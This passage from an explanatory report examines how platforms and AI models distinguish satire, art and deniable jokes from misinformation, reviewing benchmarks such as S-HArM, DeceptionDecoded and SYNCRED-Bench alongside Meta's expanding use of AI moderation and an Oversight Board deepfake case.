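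A majority label hides such disagreement, but some datasets keep every reader's answer. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes one with 18,778 social media replies in nine languages, each judged for irony by about five people. A model trained on such data can estimate what share of readers will read a reply as ironic. That estimate is more useful than a yes-or-no label to a platform worried about readers being misled.

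### How many readers take satire seriously?

In 2005, during an argument about creationism on a Christian web forum, someone said a poster had been wise to include a winking face. Nathan Poe replied that unless the author included one, it was "utterly impossible to parody a Creationist" without somebody mistaking the parody for the real thing. This became known as Poe's law, which people now apply to extreme views of any kind. Jerry Schwarz had already warned users of Usenet, an early discussion network, in 1983 that people would take unmarked satire seriously however obvious it seemed to its author.

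Poe's law predicts only that someone will mistake satire for a sincere statement. Courts already accept that, so a moderator needs to know how many people will be fooled and who they are.

*Too Many People Think Satirical News Is Real* (Garrett, Bond and Poulsen, 2019) describes a six-month study that repeatedly surveyed more than 800 Americans about false claims drawn from widely shared political stories. For eight of the 23 claims that came from *The Babylon Bee*, a conservative satire site, at least 15% of Republicans were confident the claim was true. Democrats were more often fooled by *The Onion*. Nearly one in eight Democrats was certain that Kellyanne Conway, an adviser to President Trump, had questioned the value of the rule of law.

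These figures probably overstate how many people misread the satire itself. Participants judged a bare claim, without the article's jokes or the site's name, and some may have found it plausible without having seen the article. But people also see satirical claims this way online, when somebody repeats one without naming its source.

People can find satire funny and still misread it. In *The Irony of Satire*, LaMarre, Landreville and Beam (2009) studied how 332 people understood Stephen Colbert, a comedian who was then playing a conservative television pundit. Conservatives and liberals found him about equally funny. But conservatives were more likely to say he only pretended to be joking and meant what he said, while liberals were more likely to say he was being satirical.

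A platform's choice of readers can therefore change the perceived label. A panel of liberals and a panel of conservatives could sincerely give Colbert's monologue different labels. Nationality can matter too. Oprea and Magdy recount a study in which Indian linguists relabelled tweets that Americans had already judged for sarcasm. Indians and Americans disagreed more with each other than people of the same nationality did.

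### Jokes that are meant to be deniable

Some authors deliberately make their intent unclear. In 2017 HuffPost published the style guide that the *Daily Stormer*, a neo-Nazi website, had for its writers. The guide said that outsiders should be unable to tell whether the writers were joking, and called this a ploy. Sympathetic readers could take the hatred as sincere, and the writers could tell anyone who objected that they had no sense of humour.

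The *Just Joking Report*, which the human rights organisation WITNESS produced with researchers at MIT, examines more than 70 deepfakes. Some are satire, art or activism. In others, people use comedy to attack marginalised groups while trying to escape blame. According to a summary by the Trust & Safety Professional Association, people increasingly offer "just joking!" as an excuse after a video has spread and done harm.

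Such posts are hard to fit into a collection with one intended label per item, because the author may intend followers to recognise a sincere message and critics to recognise a joke. Under Strawson's test, communication depends on intentions the speaker could openly admit to. The *Daily Stormer*'s writers could admit to the joke but not to the plan behind it, so if asked for an intended label, they would only say they were joking.

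However, a moderator shouldn't assume that every ambiguous joke is meant to give its author deniability. Deadpan satirists want all their readers to get the joke eventually, so they have no reason to send two audiences different messages.

### When moderators disagree with one another

Human moderators often disagree about the same post. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analysed five years of moderation records from 24 Reddit communities, most of them political. About one in seven cases was disputed, meaning that at least one moderator approved the content and another removed it. Trolling, where the question is often whether the writer means what they say, made up about 10% of disputed cases and 5% of undisputed ones.

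Nearly half the disputes involved an automated moderator, usually a simple bot that had removed a comment before a person restored it. One bot flagged a comment as racist because a user had jokingly called themselves a "europoor". That bot was a crude word filter, so the disagreement is little evidence of how hard the comment was to interpret.

Alipour and colleagues then gave six language models the community's rules and a comment, and compared their decisions with the last decision in the record. Each score is the average of the F1 scores for approvals and removals, and guessing would give roughly 0.5.

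| Type of case | Range across the six models |
|---|---|
| Undisputed, people only | 0.58–0.61 |
| Disputed, with a bot involved | 0.56–0.60 |
| Disputed between people | 0.39–0.52 |
| Undisputed, with a bot involved | 0.38–0.51 |

The models did much worse on disputes between people, where they were no better than guessing. But they did just as badly on undisputed cases that involved a bot, so disagreement isn't the only thing that makes a decision hard to predict. Their scores were poor even on the easiest cases. The models saw each comment without its thread, although moderators had reviewed many of the comments because of a problem with the whole thread.

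Alipour and colleagues argue that disputed cases are inherently harder and that better models may not solve them. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that the text of a comment often doesn't contain enough information to predict the outcome. A model with the thread and the user's history might do better, but it would still be predicting the last moderator's decision, which is yet another standard. When one person overruled another, the later moderator had on average 51 more days of experience, which is a reason to trust that decision but doesn't prove it was right.

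### Should a platform judge intent or likely effect?

The strongest reason to judge intent is fairness. Authors control what they mean but not who sees a post after strangers share it. If the audience's reading decided, people who disliked a satirist could get the work removed by claiming to have been fooled. Whether a small community's jokes stayed up would also depend on how outsiders took them. And a platform that relied on readers would sometimes be too lenient, as with the 50 tweets in which readers saw sarcasm that nobody had intended.

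People who have worked as moderators tend to doubt that intent can be found. In *Intent is often not knowable*, Boucher draws on thousands of moderation decisions to argue that intent is unclear and easy to hide, especially when a moderator has seconds or minutes for each case. He would instead consider how likely harm is, how severe it would be and who would suffer it. He quotes a 2023 action plan from WITNESS and MIT that advises "Don't get hung up on intent", partly because intent changes as people pass media on.

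This happened with the "OK" hand gesture. In 2017, 4chan users spread a hoax claiming that it was a secret sign for white power. Some white supremacists then began using it sincerely, so knowing what the hoaxers had meant no longer helped much in interpreting a new photograph of the gesture.

The action plan still recommends that small communities help assess intent as well as consequences. Boucher is writing about the line between misinformation and disinformation, which depends on whether a person who spreads a falsehood knows it is false. His objection is strongest against judging that kind of intent. A moderator can usually leave that question open and judge whether the post is presented as fact, which is harder for an author to hide.

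A moderator also can't avoid interpretation by looking only at effects. To predict how many people the mayor picture will mislead, it has to work out how readers will understand the caption, the account and the joke. The platform could survey readers or count confused replies after the post has spread, but some of the harm would already have happened.

A platform can use a post's likely effect to decide whether to review it early or label it, and the author's intent to decide whether to penalise them. Suppose a satirical post fools 5% of its 200,000 viewers, or 10,000 people, while a hoax fools half of its 400 viewers, or 200 people. The platform has good reason to review the satire first, and perhaps to show its source more prominently, but it would be unjust to suspend the satirist and leave the hoaxer alone.

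One drawback of this division is that a satirist may feel that a prominent label is itself a penalty. In a few cases, such as false voting instructions, the likely effect should also be enough to justify removal, and the platform can decide separately whether the author deserves a penalty.

Deniable jokes are the hardest to handle this way. If many people are taking a post as a sincere call to hatred, a platform can limit its spread without deciding what the author meant. To penalise the author, it would need evidence from outside the post, such as earlier posts that express the same view without joking, or replies in which the author encourages people who took the post seriously.

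## Can models tell art and satire from fabricated evidence in images?

The mayor picture contains no joke, unlike a sarcastic tweet or deadpan headline, where the joke is in the words. The hoaxer, the satirist and the artist all use the same file, so a vision-language model can tell their posts apart only by using the caption and the setting. Researchers have tested such models on many related tasks, including spotting AI-generated faces, fake documents and misleading charts. Tests that mix jokes and art with fabricated evidence are much rarer.

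### Humour, art or misinformation?

Skoularikis and colleagues built the test closest to the mayor case. In January 2025 they collected 9,576 posts from X and Reddit, each with some text and an image that was probably AI-generated. They divided the posts equally into humour or satire, art, and misinformation, and named the collection S-HArM. An automatic detector judged 82% of the images to be synthetic, so labelling most of them "AI-generated" would be correct but wouldn't separate the satire and art from the misinformation.

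Nobody asked the authors what they had meant. The labels came from the place where a post appeared, or from volunteers' Community Notes:

- **Humour on Reddit:** posts from communities for AI memes, or posts tagged as jokes or memes in communities for the image generators Midjourney and Stable Diffusion.
- **Art on Reddit:** posts from the same two generator communities with the tags "AI Showcase" or "Workflow Not Included".
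- **Art on X:** posts with at least five likes from a community for AI art.
- **Humour on X:** posts that a note had classed as satire.
- **Misinformation on X:** posts that a note had classed as misleading but not as satire.

Some of these labels are rough. "Workflow Not Included" seems to mean only that the poster didn't explain how they made the picture, so an untagged joke could end up labeled as art. The Community Notes labels are perceived labels, because they record how volunteers interpreted a post.

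| Label | From X | From Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Humour or satire | 436 | 2,756 |
| Art | 1,596 | 1,596 |
| Misinformation | 3,192 | 0 |

All the misinformation came from X, because the researchers found no Reddit community that reliably supplied it. This is another case where a post's source is confounded with its label. Labelling every X post as misinformation and every Reddit post as humour would be right 62.1% of the time. The models weren't told which platform a post came from, but X posts had longer texts on average, which could reveal the platform.

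There was too little real misinformation to train on, so Skoularikis and colleagues made their own training data. They took 87,522 posts with ordinary images and used Stable Diffusion to produce an AI version of each image, keeping the original text. They trained small classifiers on the results. The best one scored 96.6% on artificial posts it hadn't seen in training, but only 71.6% on the real ones.

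| What the classifier used | Accuracy on real posts |
|---|---|
| Image only | 62.9% |
| Text only | 65.4% |
| Image and text | 71.6% |

The image-only classifier did about as well as the rule that looks only at the platform, and the text-only classifier did slightly better. Combining them helped, which is reasonable evidence that the relation between a picture and its text matters. The classifier also correctly labelled 73% of the art posts from X, although all the art in its training data came from Reddit, so it wasn't just recognising which posts came from X.

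It did very badly on jokes from X.

| Label | Accuracy on X | Accuracy on Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Humour or satire | 13.6% | 69.6% |
| Art | 72.7% | 61.4% |
| Misinformation | 85.6% | No posts |

Skoularikis and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which misinformation from X outnumbered humour from X by almost eight to one. The way they found the jokes probably contributed too, because volunteers mostly write notes on posts they think other people need help with. The 436 jokes are therefore likely to include many that somebody thought readers would believe. They aren't typical of humour on X, but they are the jokes a moderator most needs to recognise.

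The problem is hard to see in the paper's summary figure, a "balanced accuracy" of 75.5% on X. Balanced accuracy is normally the average of the figures for each class, which would be (13.6 + 72.7 + 85.6) / 3, or 57.3%. Weighting the classes by their number of posts gives 75.6%, so the published figure is in effect plain accuracy on a set of posts that is 61% misinformation.

The researchers also tried Llama-3.2-11B, a small vision-language model from 2024, without training it for the task. It was right 50.1% of the time and often confused satire with misinformation. They then added an instruction to choose "misinformation" when deciding between the two, and accuracy rose to 62.3%. Asking the model to describe the image first raised accuracy further, to 66.65%.

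These gains may have come with more mistakes on satire. Each label covers a third of the posts, so a model that never answered "satire" could still score 66.7% by getting everything else right. Llama surely recognised some satirical posts, since it is unlikely to have been perfect on the other two labels, but the paper doesn't report how many. On a real platform, the added instruction would mean treating possible satire as misinformation when in doubt.

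Recognising that a picture is a joke is also easier than understanding it. *SatireDecoder* (2025) found that older models, including versions of GPT-4 and Gemini, often misunderstood the point of satirical images.

### Misleading posts made to order

Researchers can avoid guessing at an author's intent by assigning it themselves. In *Seeing Through Deception*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) started with 2,000 genuine news items, each with a picture, a caption and an article. They had GPT-4o play a news creator with a goal, such as deepening political divisions, and a plan to achieve it. GPT-4o then rewrote the caption or described a new picture for an image generator. The resulting dataset, DeceptionDecoded, contains six versions of each item, or 12,000 in total.

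One item shows people laying flowers near the place where Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 crashed. The faithful caption rewords the original. The subtly misleading caption describes the locals as "seemingly indifferent" to the crash site, and the significantly misleading one describes them as celebrating.

Wu and colleagues showed 14 vision-language models the picture and caption with the genuine article, and asked whether the creator had distorted the news to mislead readers. The table shows how often an August 2024 version of GPT-4o answered correctly.

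| Version | Caption changed | Picture changed |
|---|---|---|
| Subtly misleading | 70.2% | 51.7% |
| Significantly misleading | 93.3% | 69.3% |
| Faithful | 86.6% | 78.0% |

GPT-4o missed nearly half of the subtly misleading pictures and wrongly judged that 22% of the faithful ones were meant to mislead. A March 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro did only slightly better on subtle changes, scoring 72.0% for captions and 53.3% for pictures.

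A perfect score is unrealistic because some of the subtle cases are debatable. Three graduate students compared a sample of 240 altered items with the originals. They disagreed with one another on 36, and 32 of those were subtly misleading. One caption turned a report of wolves in Yellowstone National Park into a warning about a dangerous pack near popular hiking trails. Some of the students thought this was a fair inference, since the park has many trails.

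GPT-4o did much better when it was given the genuine article. With only the picture and caption, it caught 22% of the subtly misleading captions and 52% of the significantly misleading ones. These lower figures are a better guide to moderation, because a post doesn't usually come with a reliable account of the same event.

More realistic pictures were sometimes easier to judge. On a sample of subtly misleading pictures, GPT-4o caught 51% of those from the original image generator and 66% of those from a better one, GPT-image-1. Wu and colleagues think the better generator drew the misleading details more clearly, such as the vivid crowd and fireworks it added to a report of a fire at a power plant. GPT-4o did worse on pictures that an AI tool had edited rather than generated from scratch, catching 48% of them.

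DeceptionDecoded has two limits that matter for the mayor case. The intent is simulated, because GPT-4o was following instructions. It also contains no satire or art, so every deliberate departure from the facts counts as deception, and a model can do well by checking each post against the article. The headline "Mayor insists envelope was for recycling" would fail that check too, because it departs from any honest report about the mayor.

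Training on this data improved two small models' scores on three other collections of misinformation. The researchers didn't test whether the training also made the models flag more satire.

### Tone and hints

The captions in DeceptionDecoded sound like professional news. Wu and colleagues had some of the misleading ones rewritten in a sensational style, with instructions to keep the facts the same. For example, "Terrorist attack causes massive fire on M6" became "Catastrophic terrorist attack ignites inferno on M6". The models were more likely to miss the deception in the professional-sounding captions than in the sensational ones.

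Some of the rewritten captions also made stronger accusations, so the test didn't isolate the effect of tone. One blamed a wildfire on a "negligent government" where the original had blamed budget cuts. Still, a moderator shouldn't rely on tone, because careful hoaxers and deadpan satirists both write like reporters.

The models were even more sensitive to hints. In one experiment, the prompt said that the news came from reputable outlets, so it was unlikely to contain intentional distortions. In another, the prompt said that distortions were likely. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

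| Model | Type of item | No hint | Told to trust it | Told to suspect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Misleading | 71.1 | 29.3 | 87.6 |
| GPT-4o | Faithful | 82.3 | 97.4 | 61.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Misleading | 69.7 | 49.3 | 88.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Faithful | 86.1 | 93.9 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Misleading | 35.3 | 1.2 | 99.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Faithful | 95.9 | 99.6 | 3.4 |

Neither hint made GPT-4o better at telling the two types apart. Its two scores averaged 76.7% without a hint, 63.4% with the hint to trust the item and 74.4% with the hint to suspect it. Qwen2.5-VL-32B almost always repeated the hint instead of judging the item.

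It is reasonable to give a source's reputation some weight, as Bayes' rule does with the prior, but strong evidence should usually outweigh a general remark about the source. These models had such evidence in a genuine article that contradicted the misleading posts, and the prompt told them to rely on the evidence in the picture and text. On a platform, the remark might also come from the person under review, through the account's biography.

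More neutral changes to the prompt also changed the results. When Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o about the message a post implied, it detected 43% of the subtly misleading pictures. When they asked it to look for inconsistencies, it detected 52%, but it also wrongly flagged more of the faithful pictures.

A picture that matches its caption can also mislead a model. The smaller GPT-4o-mini caught 37% of the subtly misleading captions when it had only the caption and the article, but 19% when it also had the news picture, apparently because the picture fitted the caption. GPT-4o did slightly better with the picture. The smaller model's weakness is worrying because small models are cheap enough to run on every post, and a hoaxer with the genuine raffle photograph has a picture that fits the false caption.

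### Misleading charts

People can also mislead with accurate data, for instance by starting a chart's axis well above zero or choosing only the dates that support their argument. Blasilli and Angelini (2026), in *True (VIS) Lies*, tested 16 models on 2,336 posts from X with charts about COVID-19. Earlier researchers had classed exactly half of the posts as misleading. The models were told only that a chart might or might not be misleading, and had to decide which. The results, published in April 2026, include OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released the month before.

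| | Misleading chart | Other chart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 flagged it | 1,008 | 779 |
| GPT-5.4 did not flag it | 160 | 389 |

GPT-5.4 had a high recall of 0.86 but a precision of only 0.56, for an F1 of 0.68. Flagging every chart would have given a precision of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.67.

F1 is misleading here because it ignores the charts that a model correctly leaves alone. Blasilli and Angelini therefore rely on the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which uses all four counts:

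MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP) × (TP + FN) × (TN + FP) × (TN + FN)]

TP is the number of misleading charts the model flagged, and FN the number it missed. FP is the number of other charts it flagged, and TN the number it left alone. The result is 1 for a perfect model, 0 for one that is no better than chance and −1 for one that is always wrong. The top line is zero whenever the model flags the same share of misleading charts as of other charts. For GPT-5.4:

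MCC = (1,008 × 389 − 779 × 160) / √(1,787 × 1,168 × 1,168 × 549) ≈ 0.23

That was the best result of the 16 models. Google's Gemma 3 flagged 2,321 of the 2,336 charts and had an MCC of 0.05, despite an F1 of 0.67.

GPT-5.4 would be less precise on an ordinary feed. Only 24% of the charts in the full collection these posts came from were misleading. If GPT-5.4 made errors at the same rate there, its precision would be about 0.29, so roughly seven out of ten flags would be wrong.

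Some of those flags on approved charts might be defensible, because people disagree about what makes a chart misleading. But the models' explanations suggest that the models were mostly too ready to find fault. Blasilli and Angelini used another AI model to compare the explanations' meanings, and those for misleading charts were almost impossible to separate from those for the other charts. The explanations varied more with a chart's subject than with its flaws. Moderators therefore have little reason to trust a model's criticism of a particular chart, since the model can criticise any chart fluently.

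The researchers also asked why someone might have made each misleading chart. They listed five deliberate reasons, such as reporting selectively or hiding context, and four innocent ones, such as not knowing how to draw a good chart or caring too much about how it looks. Eleven experts in data visualisation rated how much each reason had contributed, on a scale from 0 to 6. Each expert judged 12 posts, and the researchers told them what was wrong with each chart.

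The experts tended to attribute bad design to a lack of skill and bad arguments to deliberate manipulation. When someone had cherry-picked the data, for example, the experts gave high ratings to selective reporting. The models did the same task, but none reproduced the whole pattern. Like the experts, GPT-5.4 rarely blamed bad arguments on a lack of skill, but it didn't match their ratings for selective reporting.

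Blasilli and Angelini measured how closely each model's pattern of ratings matched the experts', with 1 meaning an identical pattern. The scores for intent ranged from 0.44 to 0.73. When the models were told what was wrong with each chart, their ratings became more similar to one another's but not to the experts'.

This gap shows that a platform can't assume a model will judge motives as an expert would. It doesn't prove that the models were wrong about the authors. The experts were guessing too, so their ratings are also perceived labels, and there were only 132 sets of them.

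Hints also affected these judgements. The researchers repeated the study with 130 charts from a gallery of known visualisation mistakes. When they told the models that a chart was misleading, the larger models mainly raised their ratings for the deliberate reasons. This is a poor inference, because an honest beginner can draw a misleading chart. A moderator that reasoned this way would treat people who share a bad chart as liars.

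### Faces, documents and visible flaws

Models have become good at recognising some kinds of AI-generated image. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compared 19 models, tested in June and July 2026, with 1,667 adults. The best models beat young adults at telling real portraits from synthetic ones, but their confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right. Their verdicts were also less stable than a moderator would want. Each model first saw four practice images with the answers, and changing those images changed about a quarter of its verdicts.

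Fake documents are much harder for most models. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built *SYNCRED-Bench* by using the image generator GPT Image 2 to make 600 fake news pages, official notices, screenshots, receipts, charts and exam papers, then adding 450 real images of the same kinds. Their results date from June 2026.

| Judge | Fakes detected | Real images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 11.5% | 2.4% |
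| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.7% | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.5% | 4.0% |
| Hive AI, a commercial detector | 75.2% | 0.9% |
| Students, by majority vote | 63.0% | 27.0% |

The students judged a sample of 200 images, so their figures are less precise. The large gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and the other two general models suggests that the task isn't beyond such models. However, all the fakes came from one generator, and fakes from another might produce different results.

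When models mistook a fake for a real document, their explanations often cited its professional appearance. About 66% mentioned the layout or template, 61% features typical of apps and screenshots, and 47% the typography. A fake notice postponing an exam passed as real partly because of its consistent lettering and realistic paper texture.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but the detection rates are consistent with those reasons. The commercial models caught fakes that looked like photographs of a screen 11 percentage points less often than fakes that looked like clean digital images. A model can attribute anything odd in a photograph of a screen to glare or blur. But the models caught fakes that looked like faxes 9 points more often than the clean ones, so poor image quality doesn't always help a forger.

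A newspaper layout is good evidence that someone wants an item to look like news, but poor evidence that a newspaper produced it. A moderator needs to use the layout to judge how the item is presented, without inferring who made it, and to allow for the fact that satirists copy newspapers. *SYNCRED-Bench* doesn't test this, because it treats every synthetic document as untrustworthy. If the satire site made a mock council notice inviting residents to recycle their envelopes at the mayor's table, the benchmark would count flagging it as correct.

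Models can also flag an image correctly but fail to answer questions about what is wrong with it. *SalArt-VQA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on AI-generated images with visible flaws. The strongest model flagged 99.4% of the images but answered all four questions about the flaw correctly for only 53.3%. Models that readily detected flaws also often reported them in images that had none.

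### Is the scene in the picture real?

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EviScene*, asked whether the facts support what an image shows, regardless of how it was made. An AI-generated picture of a real event counts as supported, and a genuine photograph used in a false story counts as refuted. Their collection has 10,174 images, and they tested models on 1,527 of them. The results date from October 2026 and cover the newest models in any of these studies.

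Some models judged the image directly. Others acted as agents that could take up to 24 steps to search the web, look for similar images, read pages and examine parts of the picture, but they couldn't use fact-checking sites. In the table, accuracy is the average of the scores for supported and refuted images. "Well supported" is the share of all images for which the model gave the right verdict and adequate evidence for it.

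| Model and release date | Accuracy, direct | Well supported, direct | Accuracy, with tools | Well supported, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 75.9% | 3.7% | 78.1% | 50.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | 72.2% | 6.8% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (August 2026) | 75.6% | 9.1% | 81.6% | 42.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 62.6% | 5.6% | 62.4% | 32.7% |

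Tools improved GPT-5.5's verdicts only a little, but they greatly improved the evidence it gave. Without tools, it gave the right verdict on about 1,130 images and adequate evidence for only 56 of them. It may have had more evidence than it wrote down, or it may have judged many scenes by how plausible they looked. With tools, it was right on about 1,150 and gave adequate evidence for 771. That is a big difference for someone appealing against a removal, because it gives them sources they can check.

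Training helped a small model catch up. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on thousands of completed investigations. With tools, it then reached 79.1% accuracy and gave well-supported answers for 52.3% of the images, more than any of the larger models. Gemini 3.7 Flash graded all the answers, including its own, so small differences between models aren't very reliable.

An average can also hide a strong bias. When judging directly, Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 96.5% of the refuted images but accepted only 28.7% of the supported ones. If used as a moderator, it would wrongly reject most true images.

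The test gave the models no caption or account name, so they had no information about how anyone was presenting the picture. The mayor picture would be refuted wherever it appeared, because the restaurant meeting never happened.

The newest models have therefore mostly taken tests that leave out the hardest part of the problem.

| Test | Published | Newest or strongest general models | Does the model see the post's text? | Are there jokes or art to recognise? |
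|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-HArM (Skoularikis and colleagues) | August 2025 | Llama-3.2-11B | Yes | Yes |
| DeceptionDecoded (Wu and colleagues) | 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini | Yes | No |
| Misleading charts (Blasilli and Angelini) | April 2026 | GPT-5.4 | Yes | No |
| Fake documents (Yang and colleagues) | June 2026 | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 | No | No |
| Image factuality (Wang and colleagues) | October 2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.7 Flash | No | No |

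S-HArM is the only one of the five that tests whether a model can separate jokes and art from misinformation, and the only general-purpose model it included was small and is now two years old. A current model would very likely score higher, since it would have more information about the people and events in the posts. But a higher score could also come from recognising the writing style of X, so the score on jokes from X would be the first one to check.

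## What happens when platforms leave these judgements to AI?

Platforms are giving AI more moderation work without waiting for better tests of whether it can recognise jokes and art. Bernard notes that in January 2025 Meta said language models would give a second opinion on some moderation decisions. In March 2026 Meta announced that it was "transforming our approach" with "more advanced AI systems", according to a Guardian report quoted in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026). *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta also said AI would do more to decide which accounts break its rules and to handle appeals.

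### How much of the work AI does

Meta said in June 2026 that AI was doing 50% of its content review, according to an Axios report cited in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). Meta wanted AI to do over 90% of the review for certain content formats by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026).

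That spring Meta had cut some 8,000 jobs, or 10% of its workforce, and reshuffled another 7,000 employees, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* notes that those laid off included members of the integrity teams, which deal with disinformation, hate speech and harassment.

In August 2025, TikTok also announced that it would lay off moderators in favour of AI, as part of a plan to strengthen its "global operating model for trust and safety". Bernard cites the Wall Street Journal for this.

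Meta's 50% and TikTok's figure of over 85% aren't comparable, because Meta's is a share of review work and TikTok's is a share of the content it removes. Neither measures how often AI decides whether a post is presented as fact. A system that mostly removed nudity and spam could produce either number without ever having to judge whether a post was a joke.

### Staff complaints and Meta's reply

On 25 November 2026 the Guardian reported that several unnamed Meta employees were worried about the change. They said the AI systems struggled with nuance, especially in languages other than English, and often removed posts that should have stayed up, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026). One employee described "skeleton teams", some of which had at times lost half or two-thirds of their staff. Several times, this employee had tried to raise a problem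 with a team and found that the whole team was gone.

Meta replied that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans "when enforcing against violating content" and find 10% more actual violations. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that Meta also said people can appeal. Meta had given the same percentages in July.

The employees had watched colleagues lose their jobs, and Meta has to justify the cuts, so both have something at stake. But both accounts could be true, because mistakes about satire can increase while the total number of mistakes falls. In an invented example, human reviewers and an AI system judge the same 10,000 posts, 200 of which look as if they might be satire.

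| Type of post | Number of posts | Human mistakes | AI mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible satire | 200 | 40 | 80 |
| Everything else | 9,800 | 490 | 381 |
| All posts | 10,000 | 530 | 461 |

The AI system makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but twice as many about satire.

One employee also argued that AI can make mistakes at a greater scale because it works faster than people. Meta's figures are compatible with this too. If AI makes 13% fewer mistakes per decision but over 15% more decisions, it makes more mistakes altogether.

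In its statement, Meta didn't give separate results for each language or type of post, or explain who decided what counted as a mistake. Who decided matters a lot for satire, because if Meta scored the AI against the verdicts of reviewers who saw a post without its context, the AI could do well by copying their misreadings.

### Account bans and automated appeals

Camille Hanson and her husband run an English-teaching business from Portugal and had nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 Meta flagged her accounts for deletion, saying they had broken its rules on fraud and deception. She appealed, but a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she couldn't request another review. Constantin, who recounts the case from the New York Times, reports that more than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals.

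Accusing someone of fraud usually means accusing them of intending to deceive, so Hanson's ban may have rested on a mistaken judgement of intent. It may also have had a simpler cause, such as account activity that resembled a scam.

Athenia Rodney's case shows how easily an outsider could misjudge why Meta deleted an account. Meta deleted the accounts of her group, JuneteenthNY, over alleged child exploitation material, and she said her content was family friendly. Hackers had taken over her accounts. If they posted the material, the system could have classified it correctly and still punished the wrong person.

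A Meta spokesman replied that the company's older tools had banned all five of the accounts that the New York Times raised. This is a reasonable defence of the newer systems in those five cases, but it doesn't explain how Meta handled the appeals. An appeal checks intent best when the second reviewer learns something new, such as the joke's background or the account's history. A model that rereads the post with no new information will probably repeat its mistake.

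Some removals that look like misreadings may be deliberate. The monitoring group Repro Uncensored says Instagram restricted or suspended accounts that supported President Lula during Brazil's election runoff. WorldbyStorm (2026), in *AI social media content moderation. What could possibly go wrong?*, quotes the Guardian's account, including Meta's reply that most of the takedowns followed valid court orders or electoral regulations. If so, even a moderator that fully understood every post would have had to make most of those takedowns.

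### The faked councillor

In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a short video in which a Labour councillor in Scotland appeared to say that refugees are welcome "even if they rape our women", because white people do that too. She never said it. According to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026), the video was realistic but appeared to be AI-generated because the sound didn't quite match her facial movements.

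The councillor and one other person reported the video. Meta's systems didn't prioritise it for human review, so it stayed up. Both appealed, and again no human looked at it. The other person then took the case to the Oversight Board, and Meta's experts examined the video once the Board had selected the case. They concluded that it broke no rules and didn't need an AI label.

Meta gave three reasons for not adding a label, according to the Oversight Board's *Board to Examine AI Impersonation of British Politician* (2026): the user hadn't posted the video during an election or crisis, it had attracted little engagement, and it was satirical. Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026) words the last reason slightly differently, stating that the video "seems intended for comedic effect" and was therefore unlikely to create a particularly high risk of deceiving the public.

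There is something to be said for Meta's reading. Hardly any politician would say such a thing, and the video turns the councillor's support for refugees into a grotesque version of itself, which is a common satirical technique. But the user had posted it in an album with other material:

- a video of a protest, with apparently AI-generated audio of a man praising Antifa, a left-wing anti-fascist movement;
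- an apparently genuine photograph of several women, including the councillor, holding signs at an anti-far-right protest, with their names;
- a caption accusing the councillor of tax evasion without any evidence.

The genuine photograph makes the faked video next to it more believable, and the caption reads as a straightforward accusation. The user also didn't disclose the use of AI. Together, these details suggest that the user was presenting the video as fact, though someone could put a crude joke in an album of sincere attacks. A model given only the video would miss most of this evidence.

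Even if the user was joking, the video could still have been likely to deceive viewers. Surveys have found that many people believe claims from the well-known satire sites *The Babylon Bee* and *The Onion*. This video came from a Facebook user and had no comparable signal that it was a joke.

Meta used the same reasoning in a Hungarian case. An eight-second video, apparently AI-generated, showed Péter Magyar, then the opposition leader and later prime minister, complaining about campaign robocalls. The caption claimed it explained why he had been "raging" in an interview he had walked out of. Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Hungarian Politician* states that the video seemed intended for comedic effect and didn't merit a label. But the caption presented the video as the explanation for a real event, which gave viewers some reason to think it was real.

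EFCSN, a network of European fact-checking organisations, told the Oversight Board that satirical intent should not exempt AI-generated content from labels. The Board never ruled on the Hungarian video because the user deleted it, according to its *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election* (2026).

### Whom did the councillor video attack?

On 17 September 2026 the Board ordered Meta to remove the councillor video, but its members disagreed about both hate speech and labels.

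| Question | Majority | Minorities |
|---|---|---|
| Was the video hate speech against refugees? | Yes, it accused refugees as a group of serious sexual crimes | No, it attacked the politician's alleged views |
| If it hadn't been hate speech, what should Meta have done about the deception? | Left it up with a "High Risk AI" label | One minority preferred a milder "AI Info" label, and another would have removed it |

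The members who preferred the milder label saw the video as familiar political satire, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Oversight Board Orders Facebook Deepfakes Removed* (2026). Those who would have removed it cited the severity of the harm and how few AI labels Meta applies in practice. Meta had argued that the video accused only *some* refugees.

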